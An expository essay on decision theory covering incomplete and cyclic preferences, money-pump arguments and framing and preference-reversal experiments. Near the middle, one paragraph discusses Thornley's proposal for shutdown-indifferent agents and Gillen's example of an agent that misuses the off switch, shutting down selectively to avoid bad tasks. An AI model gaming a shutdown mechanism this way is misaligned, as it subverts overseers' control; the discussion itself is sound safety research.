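| Teacher (T) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

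Both functions rank A+ above A, but they disagree about how B compares with either. A large enough raise would end this disagreement. If the accountant's pay rose to 10.5, u₂ would also reach 6.0 and Marta would prefer accountancy. We can read the two functions as two ways of making a vague ranking precise, two guesses about a ranking she does not know, or two sides of a conflict that no ranking resolves.

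Lotteries create a new problem. The two functions rank teaching and A differently, and also teaching and B, so Marta prefers neither career to teaching. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 5.5 on both functions, compared with 5.4 for teaching. She therefore prefers the coin toss to teaching, although she knows it will give her a career she does not prefer to teaching.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats this as a serious defect. Its axiom of Negative Dominance allows a preference for one lottery over another only if some outcome of the first is preferable to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. Someone who finds Marta's preference for the coin toss unreasonable must therefore give up independence as well as completeness.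 In her defence, both ways of weighing her concerns favour the toss in advance, though this may not reassure her once the coin has landed.

A second puzzle arises when a coin toss decides which career each ticket gives. Suppose one ticket gives Marta A on heads and B on tails, and another gives her a slightly better version of B on heads and A+ on tails. The second ticket offers the same chances of better versions of the two careers. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she must prefer it, and both of her utility functions give it a higher expected utility. Taking the first ticket may seem reasonable because, however the coin lands, she does not prefer the career the second would have given her.

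### The money pump for gaps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off. Suppose Marta holds offer A+ and someone proposes to swap it for B. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. If the person then proposes to swap B for A, she may accept again for the same reason. She would end up with A, which pays 500 euros less than A+ and is no better in any other way.

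Marta does not have to make these trades. In the money pump for cyclic preferences, she would prefer each trade to refusing it, but here she can refuse either swap without acting against a preference. Thornley's reply, which he first gave in 2023, builds on this by proposing that an agent never choose an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. If Marta follows this policy, she will refuse to take A once she has given up A+ for B.

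The policy never makes an agent choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. Suppose an agent can take X now, or wait and choose between Y and Z. It waits only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy forbids Y and the agent has to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y, but then Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have waited.

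The policy does make choices depend on the past. Suppose Jonas has the same preferences as Marta but was offered the band first. He may swap B for A, while she has to refuse that swap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson considers it irrational for preferences to depend on the past in this way. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know whether an artificial agent can make a plan and stick to it, and it clearly can. The charge also seems weak in Marta's case, since she has no preference between A and B and uses the past only to choose between them.

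Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the reply into a formal rule. It starts from a rule in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rationality requires only that no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons form a cycle with a strict preference in it, so preferences need not be complete or even transitive. Under his rule, an agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another, then every option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and so on. Petersen applies this procedure to whole plans. At each step, his agent chooses among the plans that are still acceptable, and picks one that was not worse than another available plan at any earlier point.

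Petersen proves that no series of trades can force such an agent into a certain loss, and that the agent will never choose trades that lead to one. Without uncertainty, the first result holds even for agents that consider only one trade at a time. The second requires agents to plan ahead, but it also holds under uncertainty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite both replies in arguing that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

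### A committee whose members can veto

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had earlier pictured agents with gaps differently, as committees in which each member can veto any trade. His example in *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) is an agent that likes pepperoni and mushroom on its pizza but will not swap one for the other, whichever it has. It behaves like a committee of two, with one member who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms. He argues that if an agent has finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences, some committee of this kind represents them. In effect, each member has one of the utility functions in the set. Wentworth suggests that people may also work roughly like this, with inner parts that negotiate over what to do. He also gives the example of a financial market, where a trade goes through only if it makes none of the traders involved worse off.

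In this picture, an agent with no preference between two options keeps the one it has. Thornley points out that this rule gives no guidance when the agent has nothing yet, as when Marta chooses her first job. It does protect her from the money pump, because she would refuse to swap A+ for B. But if she holds A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+, she refuses the first trade because one of her utility functions ranks B below A. She therefore keeps A and misses the raise.

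Wentworth came to see this as a serious flaw. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with such gaps can do better by completing its preferences. They credit the idea to Nate Soares, who gives his version of the discussion in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Their example is a shared pizza, with these utilities for three of the toppings:

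| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. Whether both gain from it depends on how often each trade comes up.

Suppose David and John start with mushroom on 20 evenings, when they can only swap it for anchovy, and with anchovy on 50 evenings, when they can only swap it for pepperoni. Without a contract, David's total utility is 20 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 170 and John's is 20 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 90. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy 20 times and pepperoni 50 times. John's total rises to 170, but David's falls to 160, so David would not sign.

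Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw. John gives up his veto for certain, and a draw made when they sign the contract removes David's with a probability of 40 per cent. On average they still eat anchovy 50 times, but the contract in effect replaces the mushroom pizzas with 20 pepperoni ones. David expects 190 and John 110, so each gains 20.

They argue that the same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third, as with A, A+ and B in the small-improvement argument. If an agent has no three options related in this way, a utility function can represent its preferences by treating every lack of preference as a tie. They conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to become utility maximisers.

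Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof, and point out several weaknesses. David and John plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they also planned their trades, they might accept a worse pizza to exchange it for a better one later, and the values of the toppings would change as time ran out. They might also disagree about which trades will be offered, and then there may be no single probability that suits both.

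In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument covers only agents that veto trades one at a time. An agent that looks ahead can compare whole sequences of trades. If it knows that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it accepts the anchovy and needs no contract. If it doesn't know this, it misses the pepperoni, but it is unaware of the loss and so has no reason to change its preferences. He accepts that a designer who foresees the trades might complete the preferences of an agent that can't foresee them, but this is a claim about what designers would do. That claim also requires some trades to be more likely than others. If choosing B is as likely to lead to an offer of A+ as choosing A is to lead to an offer of a better version of B, the agent misses an improvement half the time whatever it prefers.

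### When the trades are uncertain

Wentworth answers that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which trades it will be able to make. Suppose Marta must choose between A and B, and if she takes B, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will let her swap it for A+. Thornley extends his rule to this case. Marta first works out how likely she would be to accept the swap, so that she can treat choosing B as a lottery between A+ and B. If she has no preference between that lottery and A, Thornley considers either choice acceptable.

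Jeremy Gillen, another participant in the discussion, objects that Marta should never take A. If she takes B and accepts A+ whenever she can, then half the time she gets A+, which is better than A, and otherwise she gets B, which is not worse. Thornley replies that B may still be worse than A in a way she cares about, such as pay. He also shows that Gillen's principle leads to cycles. Write A− and B− for slightly worse versions of the two careers, and B+ for a better version of B. By the principle, Marta must prefer:

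- B to a coin toss between B− and A+, because B beats B− and is not worse than A+;
- that toss to A, because A+ beats A and B− is not worse than A;
- A to a coin toss between A− and B+, for the same kind of reason;
- that toss to B, which completes the cycle.

This is a strong reply to the principle, but a weaker version of Gillen's objection still holds. Suppose Marta tosses a coin to choose between A and B and keeps whatever she gets, so she ends up with each half the time. If she instead takes B and accepts A+ whenever it is available, she ends up with A+ half the time and B half the time, which is better according to both of her utility functions. This matters for Thornley because he defines a lack of preference as choosing at random, and an agent that can plan its own random choices has a reason to change how it makes them.

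Gillen also proposed a money pump in which the agent would pay to complete its preferences in advance. He later conceded that when the agent knows the trades, the pump works only against agents that sometimes take A, and that an agent following Thornley's rule never takes A if A+ is certain to be available. He still objects that an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it behaves just like one with complete preferences.

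### Whether the gaps last

After enough choices, the rule might leave the agent acting as if it had no gaps in its preferences, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern. In one of his examples, a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay, because it picked a plan arbitrarily and is now carrying it out.

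In practice, some gaps close when new options appear unexpectedly. If Marta gives up A+ for B and someone later unexpectedly offers her A, she has to refuse it, as if she preferred B to A. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. Suppose her options fall into groups, such as office jobs and artistic jobs, and she can compare any two options within a group but no two from different groups. However many choices she faces, she can still choose the best option from any group.

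Wentworth replies in the comments that this moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. If the agent then acts as though its preferences were complete, it hardly matters that it could have picked another plan. Petersen answers that what an agent could have picked shows whether it had a preference.

Thornley and Gillen are partly talking about different evidence. Suppose an agent trades A for B, then B for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+, a slightly better version of B. Thornley takes this to rule out complete preferences, because the first two trades suggest indifference, and the third should then be attractive. Gillen replies that an agent that wanted A all along could have taken a roundabout route to it. He is right about any single series of actions, but an observer who could offer the same options many times, in different orders, could tell that agent from one with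 incomplete preferences.

Thornley and Petersen have shown that incomplete preferences do not by themselves force an agent into guaranteed losses. Wentworth and Lorell have given a good argument that an agent which vetoes trades one at a time would gain by filling the gaps in its preferences, and Gillen has shown that random choice can waste opportunities even for an agent that plans. These results don't prove that capable agents will end up with complete preferences or that they will keep their gaps. Thornley concedes that an agent may not object to losing a gap, since whichever preference replaces it will never lead to a choice that is worse by the agent's current preferences.

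This question matters in practice because some researchers want to build artificial agents that leave some outcomes unranked. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* recommends such objectives for systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run, so that they will not resist shutdown. Gillen describes how such an agent might still misuse the off switch. Suppose it gets a good task 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent of the time, and shuts itself down at random in half of all cases. It can do better by shutting down every time the task is bad and 44.4 per cent of the time when it is good. The overall chance of shutdown is still 50 per cent, but the agent now avoids every bad task.

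## Cyclic preferences and the money-pump argument

An agent with a preferential gap has no verdict on some pairs of options. An agent with cyclic preferences can have a verdict on every pair, but its verdicts lead in a circle. Marta's holidays formed a cycle when she preferred whichever did better on more of her three wants. Suppose Jonas uses the same rule to choose between three flats, which he scores out of ten:

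| Flat | Size | Quiet | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6 |

A beats B on size and quiet, B beats C on size and light, and C beats A on quiet and light. Jonas therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function for these preferences would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

The cycle arises because Jonas counts wins and ignores their margins. B leads C by one point on light and A leads C by six on size, but each lead counts as one win. If he added the scores instead, he would rank C first with 18, A second with 17 and B last with 16.

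Suppose someone compares two options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage for one option, and adds up the advantages. Tversky (1969) proved in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that, with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if each advantage is proportional to the difference in value behind it, which amounts to adding up each option's scores. Otherwise, some options will form a cycle, even if the person uses all the available information.

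Ignoring small differences can produce a cycle even when the options have only two attributes. Tversky imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. She hires the applicant with the higher IQ if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and the lower an applicant's IQ, the more experience they have. She prefers the applicant with 120 to the one with 123, and the one with 123 to the one with 126, but the one with 126 to the one with 120.

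### Tversky's gambles

To find out whether people really choose this way, Tversky designed five gambles, each offering a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize in dollars but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing a with e.

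He tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who tended to choose this way. They had picked the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, and had picked e over a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make it harder to remember earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of the gambles they had chosen for real money.

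People do not always answer the same question the same way, so Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight participants had cyclic preferences, and in five cases the violation was statistically significant. The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. Another participant accurately described his strategy, which was to choose by the prize when the chances of winning were close and by the chances when they were not. He didn't think this would make his choices intransitive, though he wasn't sure.

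Tversky found similar results when students chose between college applicants from profiles of their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He selected 15 of 36 students in the same way, and 31 per cent of their triples of choices were cyclic, compared with the 20 per cent that a transitive model predicted. One student who saw his own cycle said he must have made a mistake. But when Tversky explained the rule that produces such cycles, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

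These experiments were designed to test whether reliable cycles can occur, not to measure how common they are. The results also depended on the spacing of the gambles. When Tversky gave 36 new students several sets of gambles, 13 met his screening criterion with the original set, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

### Real cycles or changing rankings?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that the choices a person makes most often can form a cycle even if he never has a cyclic preference. Suppose Jonas ranks three flats A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. He then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. By Tversky's standard his preferences are cyclic, but each day he has an ordinary ranking.

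Changing rankings cannot explain every set of choices. If Jonas chose A over B on 90 per cent of days and B over C on 90 per cent, his ranking would have to put A above B and B above C on at least 80 per cent of days. On those days a transitive ranking also puts A above C, so he would have to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If he did so only 70 per cent of the time, changing rankings could not explain his choices.

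Regenwetter and colleagues used limits of this kind to reanalyse Tversky's data. Six of his eight participants exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, updating the prizes for inflation and adding two new sets of gambles. Only two of the resulting 54 sets of choices significantly exceeded the limits, and both came from the same student.

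But a good fit doesn't prove that the preferences were transitive. Suppose Jonas always has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A but makes a mistake a third of the time. He would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, just as he would with three changing rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a model with intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but they argue that it would have to compete with a very simple model that already fits almost everything.

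Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) tested two such competitors in *Violations of transitive preference*. In one model, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances. In the other, they treat small differences in chances differently from large ones, as Tversky suggested. The researchers applied both models to Tversky's experiment and four later ones, with 116 participants, including 26 who had only taken part in screening. They found strong evidence for a model with cyclic majorities for 41 people, and for 27 the evidence favoured a model that also broke the limits on changing rankings.

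The violations were also fairly predictable. In four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues used the same people's other choices to predict who would have cyclic majorities. The evidence favoured a model with cyclic majorities for 20 of the 29 people predicted to have them, and for five of the other 31. If cyclic choices were just noise, the predictions should not have worked this well. The evidence was much weaker in Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment, where the favoured model broke the limits on changing rankings for only one of 18 participants.

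A minority of people therefore probably really do have cyclic preferences, at least among gambles designed to produce them. Even if changing rankings explain all the data, so that preferences are transitive at the moment of each choice, people still don't have a fixed ranking of the gambles.

### The money pump

The standard argument against the rationality of cyclic preferences is that they expose an agent to pointless losses. Suppose Jonas has flat A and 10 euros, and will pay 1 euro for any exchange he prefers. A dealer offers him C for A, then B for C, then A for B. He accepts each time and ends up back in flat A with 7 euros. The dealer can then start again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Ramsey. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed it in 1955.

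Jonas could escape the money pump by refusing to pay for anything. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) replies that if he strictly prefers C to A, he must prefer it by some margin, so a small enough sacrifice, not necessarily of money, should be worth making to get C. The argument also assumes that earlier sacrifices don't make him unwilling to make another.

A better objection is that Jonas can look ahead. The argument would prove little if the dealer succeeded only by hiding the later offers, because anyone can lose to someone who knows more. Suppose Jonas knows all three offers and only the last costs 1 euro. Suppose also that he prefers flat A with 1 euro less (A−) to B, and C to A−. If he reached the third offer, he would swap B for A−. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it leaves him with C, which he prefers. So he accepts the first offer, refuses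 the second and keeps C without paying anything.

Planning protects him only if he also predicts whether he will keep to the plan. Suppose he decides to accept two trades and stop at B. Once he has B, he will still prefer A−, so he will abandon the plan and pay.

### Pumps that work with foresight

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, found a way to exploit an agent that looks ahead, using a persistent dealer who still makes three offers in total but repeats any that Jonas refuses. If Jonas refuses the second offer, to swap C for B, the dealer repeats it and Jonas accepts, since it is his last chance. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between ending with A− and ending with B, so he accepts it and then swaps B for A−. If he refuses the first offer, he will accept it when the dealer repeats it, then swap C for B and end with B, because no offers remain. Accepting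 the first offer immediately leads to A−, which he prefers to B, so he makes all three trades.

This version requires Jonas to predict what he would do after choosing irrationally. If he had already made one irrational choice, he might reasonably doubt that his next one would be rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by changing the offers:

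1. Jonas can pay 1 euro to keep A, with no further offers.
2. If he refuses, he can swap A for B, with no further offers.
3. If he refuses again, he can swap A for C.

He would take C at the third offer, so the second offer is a choice between B now and C later. He prefers B, so the first offer is a choice between A− now and B later. He prefers A−, so he pays 1 euro for a flat he could have kept for free.

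On this reasoning, the rational choice at each offer ends the series, so Jonas never has to predict what he would do after a mistake. If it were rational to refuse both of the first two offers, he could trust himself to take C at the third. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would be irrational. If it were rational to refuse only the first offer, he could trust himself to take B at the second, but he prefers A− to B. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational.

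The method works for cycles of any length, and the loss can be very large. Suppose that, however much Jonas has paid, he would still pay 1 cent more for a flat he prefers to the next one. The dealer prepares a long series of offers, each 1 cent cheaper than the last, ending with C for 1 cent. By the same reasoning, Jonas would accept the offer before that, B for 2 cents, and the one before that, A for 3 cents. If the series is long enough, he would accept the first offer, which is to keep A for just over a million dollars.

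### Ways to resist the pump

Paying may be the best Jonas can do, because he cannot make his later self refuse B, and *Money-Pump Arguments* agrees that paying is rational given his preferences. But the argument is against the preferences themselves, because their cycle is why he cannot count on himself to keep A.

Jonas could also redescribe the outcomes. Paying for A when he could have kept it for free may be worse than just having A and 1 euro less, and he might prefer B to this humiliation. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a rule like Broome's to reply that this difference does not count because it is irrational to care about it. The pump therefore works against Jonas only if we accept that judgment.

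A third reply is that Jonas could remember his earlier choices. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions why an agent should ignore its past, though it does not defend cyclic preferences. The pump does assume that only the options still available matter to his choice. If Jonas resolved to refuse all three offers and stuck to it, he would keep A for free.

However, he would then have to turn down C at the third offer, although he prefers it to A. An agent with preferential gaps can follow this kind of policy without choosing against any of its strict preferences, but the policy protects Jonas from the dealer only if he acts against one of his.

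### Could a cycle be reasonable?

Most theorists consider intransitive preferences irrational, but Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) name Peter Fishburn and others as exceptions. Among philosophers, Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have given the best-known arguments that "better than" itself is not transitive. If they are right, someone who always preferred the better option would have cyclic preferences.

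Their arguments use a long spectrum of outcomes. Suppose we measure pain on a scale from 1 to 100, and start with a year of torture at 100. Three years at 99 seem worse, because they last much longer and hurt almost as much. Nine years at 98 seem worse still. If we keep tripling the duration and lowering the pain by one point, we end with more than 10⁴⁷ years of pain at 1, which is like a very mild headache. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, yet many people think the mild headache would be better than the year of torture.

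The structure resembles that of Tversky's gambles. Duration determines the preference between neighbouring outcomes, where the difference in pain is small, and intensity determines the preference between the first and last outcomes. But Tversky's participants may have ignored small differences to save effort, whereas Temkin thinks that different considerations can really matter in different comparisons. If he is right, how good an outcome is depends on what we compare it with, so no single number can express its value.

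One reply is to distrust the final comparison. Nobody can imagine 10⁴⁷ years, and Broome argues that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. If badness is intensity multiplied by duration, every step makes things worse, by a factor of almost 3 at the start of the spectrum and 1.5 at the end, so the mild headache is the worst outcome. This ranking is consistent, but many people cannot accept that conclusion.

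Another reply is to reject one of the steps. Suppose no amount of pain at level 10 or below could be as bad as a year of torture. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve pointed out in 2003 that any pain above this level could still be less bad than some slightly milder pain that lasts much longer. The steps might shrink as they approach the limit, for example from 100 to 55, 32.5 and 21.25, each halving the remaining distance to 10. No finite number of such steps would reach a mild pain, so no cycle follows. If each step is a full point, at least one must fail, and it seems arbitrary for the step from 11 to 10 to matter so much. But if the boundary of "mild" pain is vague, we should not expect it to be obvious which step fails.

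Davidson defends transitivity more generally by comparing preference with length. He argues that if "longer than" were not transitive, we could not measure length with numbers, so we should interpret "preferred to" as transitive too. The argument shows that a utility function cannot represent cyclic preferences, but this does not seem enough to defend transitivity, because Temkin could agree and still insist that the comparisons are correct.

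In Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each causing slightly more pain than the last. Every week he can stay at the current setting or advance by one and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. Each advance seems worth the money because the extra pain is negligible. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and would gladly give it all up to return to 0, so he has in effect money-pumped himself without a dealer.

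However, the man could not end up in agony if neighbouring settings felt the same on average. Suppose he rated the pain at each setting many times, and the average rose from 0 at the lowest setting to 100 at the highest. Some of the steps must then raise the average, even if he can't detect the change on any one occasion. He could weigh these small increases in pain against the money and find a setting at which to stop. Quinn's own solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Either method lets him avoid agony, but he needs more than one pairwise comparison a week to find the stopping point.

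### What the loss gives an agent reason to do

Jonas might not accept that the dealer harmed him. Every trade was an improvement by his own standards, so why should he trust the comparison between A and A− rather than the three that led him from A to A−? This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because his preferences among A, B and C would still form a cycle even if he stopped caring about money.

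How much reason Jonas has to change his preferences depends on his circumstances. If he has a one in 1,000 chance of meeting such a dealer once and would lose 1 euro, the expected loss is a tenth of a cent, which could easily matter less to him than the effort of reconsidering his preferences. Even without a dealer, he will never finish choosing if he compares the flats in his head and always moves on to the one he prefers. He could end the search by treating all three as equally good, but he would have to give up all three of his preferences between them.

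Avoiding losses also doesn't prove that an agent has a ranking. In the first pump, Jonas avoided a loss by looking ahead, though his preferences were still cyclic. He could also avoid losses all his life simply because nobody ever made him a series of offers that exploited the cycle.

The pump also doesn't tell him which preference to change. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's version, reversing any one of the three protects him:

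- If he reverses his preference for C over A, he ranks the flats A, B, C, refuses every offer and keeps A.
- If he reverses his preference for B over C, he ranks them C, A, B and waits for C.
- If he reverses his preference for A over B, he ranks them B, C, A and takes B.

All three repairs cost him nothing, but he cannot use his present preferences to choose between them, because he ranks flats A, C and B in a circle. He even considers the last repair worse than losing money to the dealer, since he prefers A− to B. He needs some further reason to choose, such as realising that a six-point lead on size counted the same as a one-point lead on light under his rule.

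## Experiments on context-dependent choice

A preference cycle needs at least three options, but a person's preferences can conflict over just two if they prefer A to B in one setting and B to A in another. Experimenters have produced such reversals by changing the wording of a question, the method of answering it and the other options available.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme,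 while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the first programme, although it has the same consequences under both wordings.

Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least 72 − 22 = 50 per cent of students would have picked the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other.

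Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose saving x lives has a value of √x and losing x lives has a value of −√x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2. But 400 certain deaths are worth −20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3. The wording changes the reference point, so the certain option has the higher value when outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble does when they are described as deaths.

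The results of this experiment could be consistent with a fixed ranking. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a student who cared only about the average would be indifferent between them, and the wording could decide the choice without contradicting any preference. Indifference cannot explain the answers to another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, in which 150 people made two decisions at once. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The most common combination, chosen by 73 per cent, was the certain gain with the risky loss. Together these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which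 is $10 better either way, but only 3 per cent chose them. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

The disease problem has replicated well in much larger samples. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, included it in a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, tested it on 88,181 people in 47 countries. The odds of choosing the certain programme were about 3.5 times as high when the question mentioned lives saved. An effect of this size could reduce the share choosing that programme from 65 to 35 per cent. In the original experiment the odds were about nine times as high, so the true effect is probably much smaller than the one reported in textbooks.

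Rachev and colleagues found an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.69, compared with 0.60 in Klein and colleagues' data. They attribute the difference partly to the stress of the pandemic, although they recruited people through social media and their samples were not representative. *To save or lose?* (2022) analysed responses from 102,830 people in 49 countries, but these come from the same survey, so it is not a separate replication.

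### What the wording leaves out

One objection is that the two versions do not give the same information. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean *at least* 200. The psychologist David Mandel argued that more precise wording would eliminate or greatly reduce the effect. *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013) tested this and found that the effect survived precise wording.

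*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) examined the objection more thoroughly. It combined nine descriptions in terms of gains with nine in terms of losses and tested the 81 resulting versions of the comparison on 906 people online and 521 students. The usual effect could grow, disappear or reverse depending on which details the options mentioned, but it also appeared when both options stated in full how many people would live and how many would die. Only 97 participants had seen those complete descriptions, so *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, of whom 477 saw them. The effect persisted, and DeKay (2024) put it at half the size of the standard effect.

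Missing information therefore seems to explain a good part of the classic result. The rest is harder to reconcile with a ranking of outcomes, unless people are indifferent between the programmes or have no preference between them.

### Choosing and pricing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of several pairs, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every pair contained a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a low chance of a large one. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 students (73 per cent) set a higher price on the long shot.

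Suppose Jonas chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. If his prices are accurate, he finds the long shot exactly as good as $6 and the safe bet exactly as good as $3.80. He prefers $6 to $3.80, so by transitivity he should prefer the long shot. Psychologists use the term *procedure invariance* for the assumption that different methods of asking reveal the same preference.

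Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, doubted that this result mattered for economics and described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They thought people might answer carelessly when nothing is at stake, or ask too high a price because sellers usually do. In one of their pairs, the safe bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, and the long shot had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The bets are worth $3.86 and $3.85 on average.

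The experimenters gave 44 people a flat fee and paid another 46 according to their decisions. To encourage honest prices, they drew a random offer for each bet they used for payment. If the offer was at least as high as the person's price, the person sold the bet for the full offer. Otherwise, the person kept the bet and played it. People therefore had no reason to misstate what a bet was worth to them, since a higher price could only make them miss a good sale and a lower one could only commit them to a bad sale.

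| Payment | Chose the safe bet | Of these, priced the long shot higher | Of those who chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 49% | 56% | 11% |
| According to decisions | 36% | 70% | 13% |

Real money neither removed the effect nor clearly strengthened it. Economists often cite the rise from 56 to 70 per cent as evidence that incentives make reversals more common, but fewer people in the second group chose the safe bet. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of pairs in which people priced the long shot higher but chose the safe bet, which was about 27 per cent in the first group and 25 per cent in the second. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on anything like the scale of the disease problem, but many laboratories have reproduced the effect. In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic reproduced it in a Las Vegas casino with gamblers who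 staked their own money.

A reversal could also come from cyclic preferences rather than from the method of asking. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two explanations by also asking people to choose between each bet and a certain sum. Suppose the sum is $5, between Jonas's two prices. If he prefers the long shot to $5 and $5 to the safe bet, but chooses the safe bet over the long shot, his preferences are cyclic. If he prefers $5 to the long shot, his price of $6 was too high. Only about 10 per cent of the reversals were cycles. In about two-thirds of the reversals, people had simply overpriced the long shot, probably because they give more weight to the size of the prize when they have to answer in dollars.

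Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that the pricing procedure may give people who violate independence, as many do in Allais's examples, good reason to name a price other than their true value. This makes the evidence from priced bets harder to interpret, but it does not affect Tversky and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of choice, which led to few cycles.

### An option that nobody wants

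In the decoy effect, adding an unattractive option makes another option more popular. Suppose travelers are choosing between a hotel rated 9 for 120 euros a night and one rated 7 for 70 euros. A third hotel, rated 8.5 for 130 euros, is then added. It has a lower rating and a higher price than the first hotel, but a better rating than the cheap one. If the decoy effect occurs, more travelers will book the first hotel, though almost nobody will book the third.

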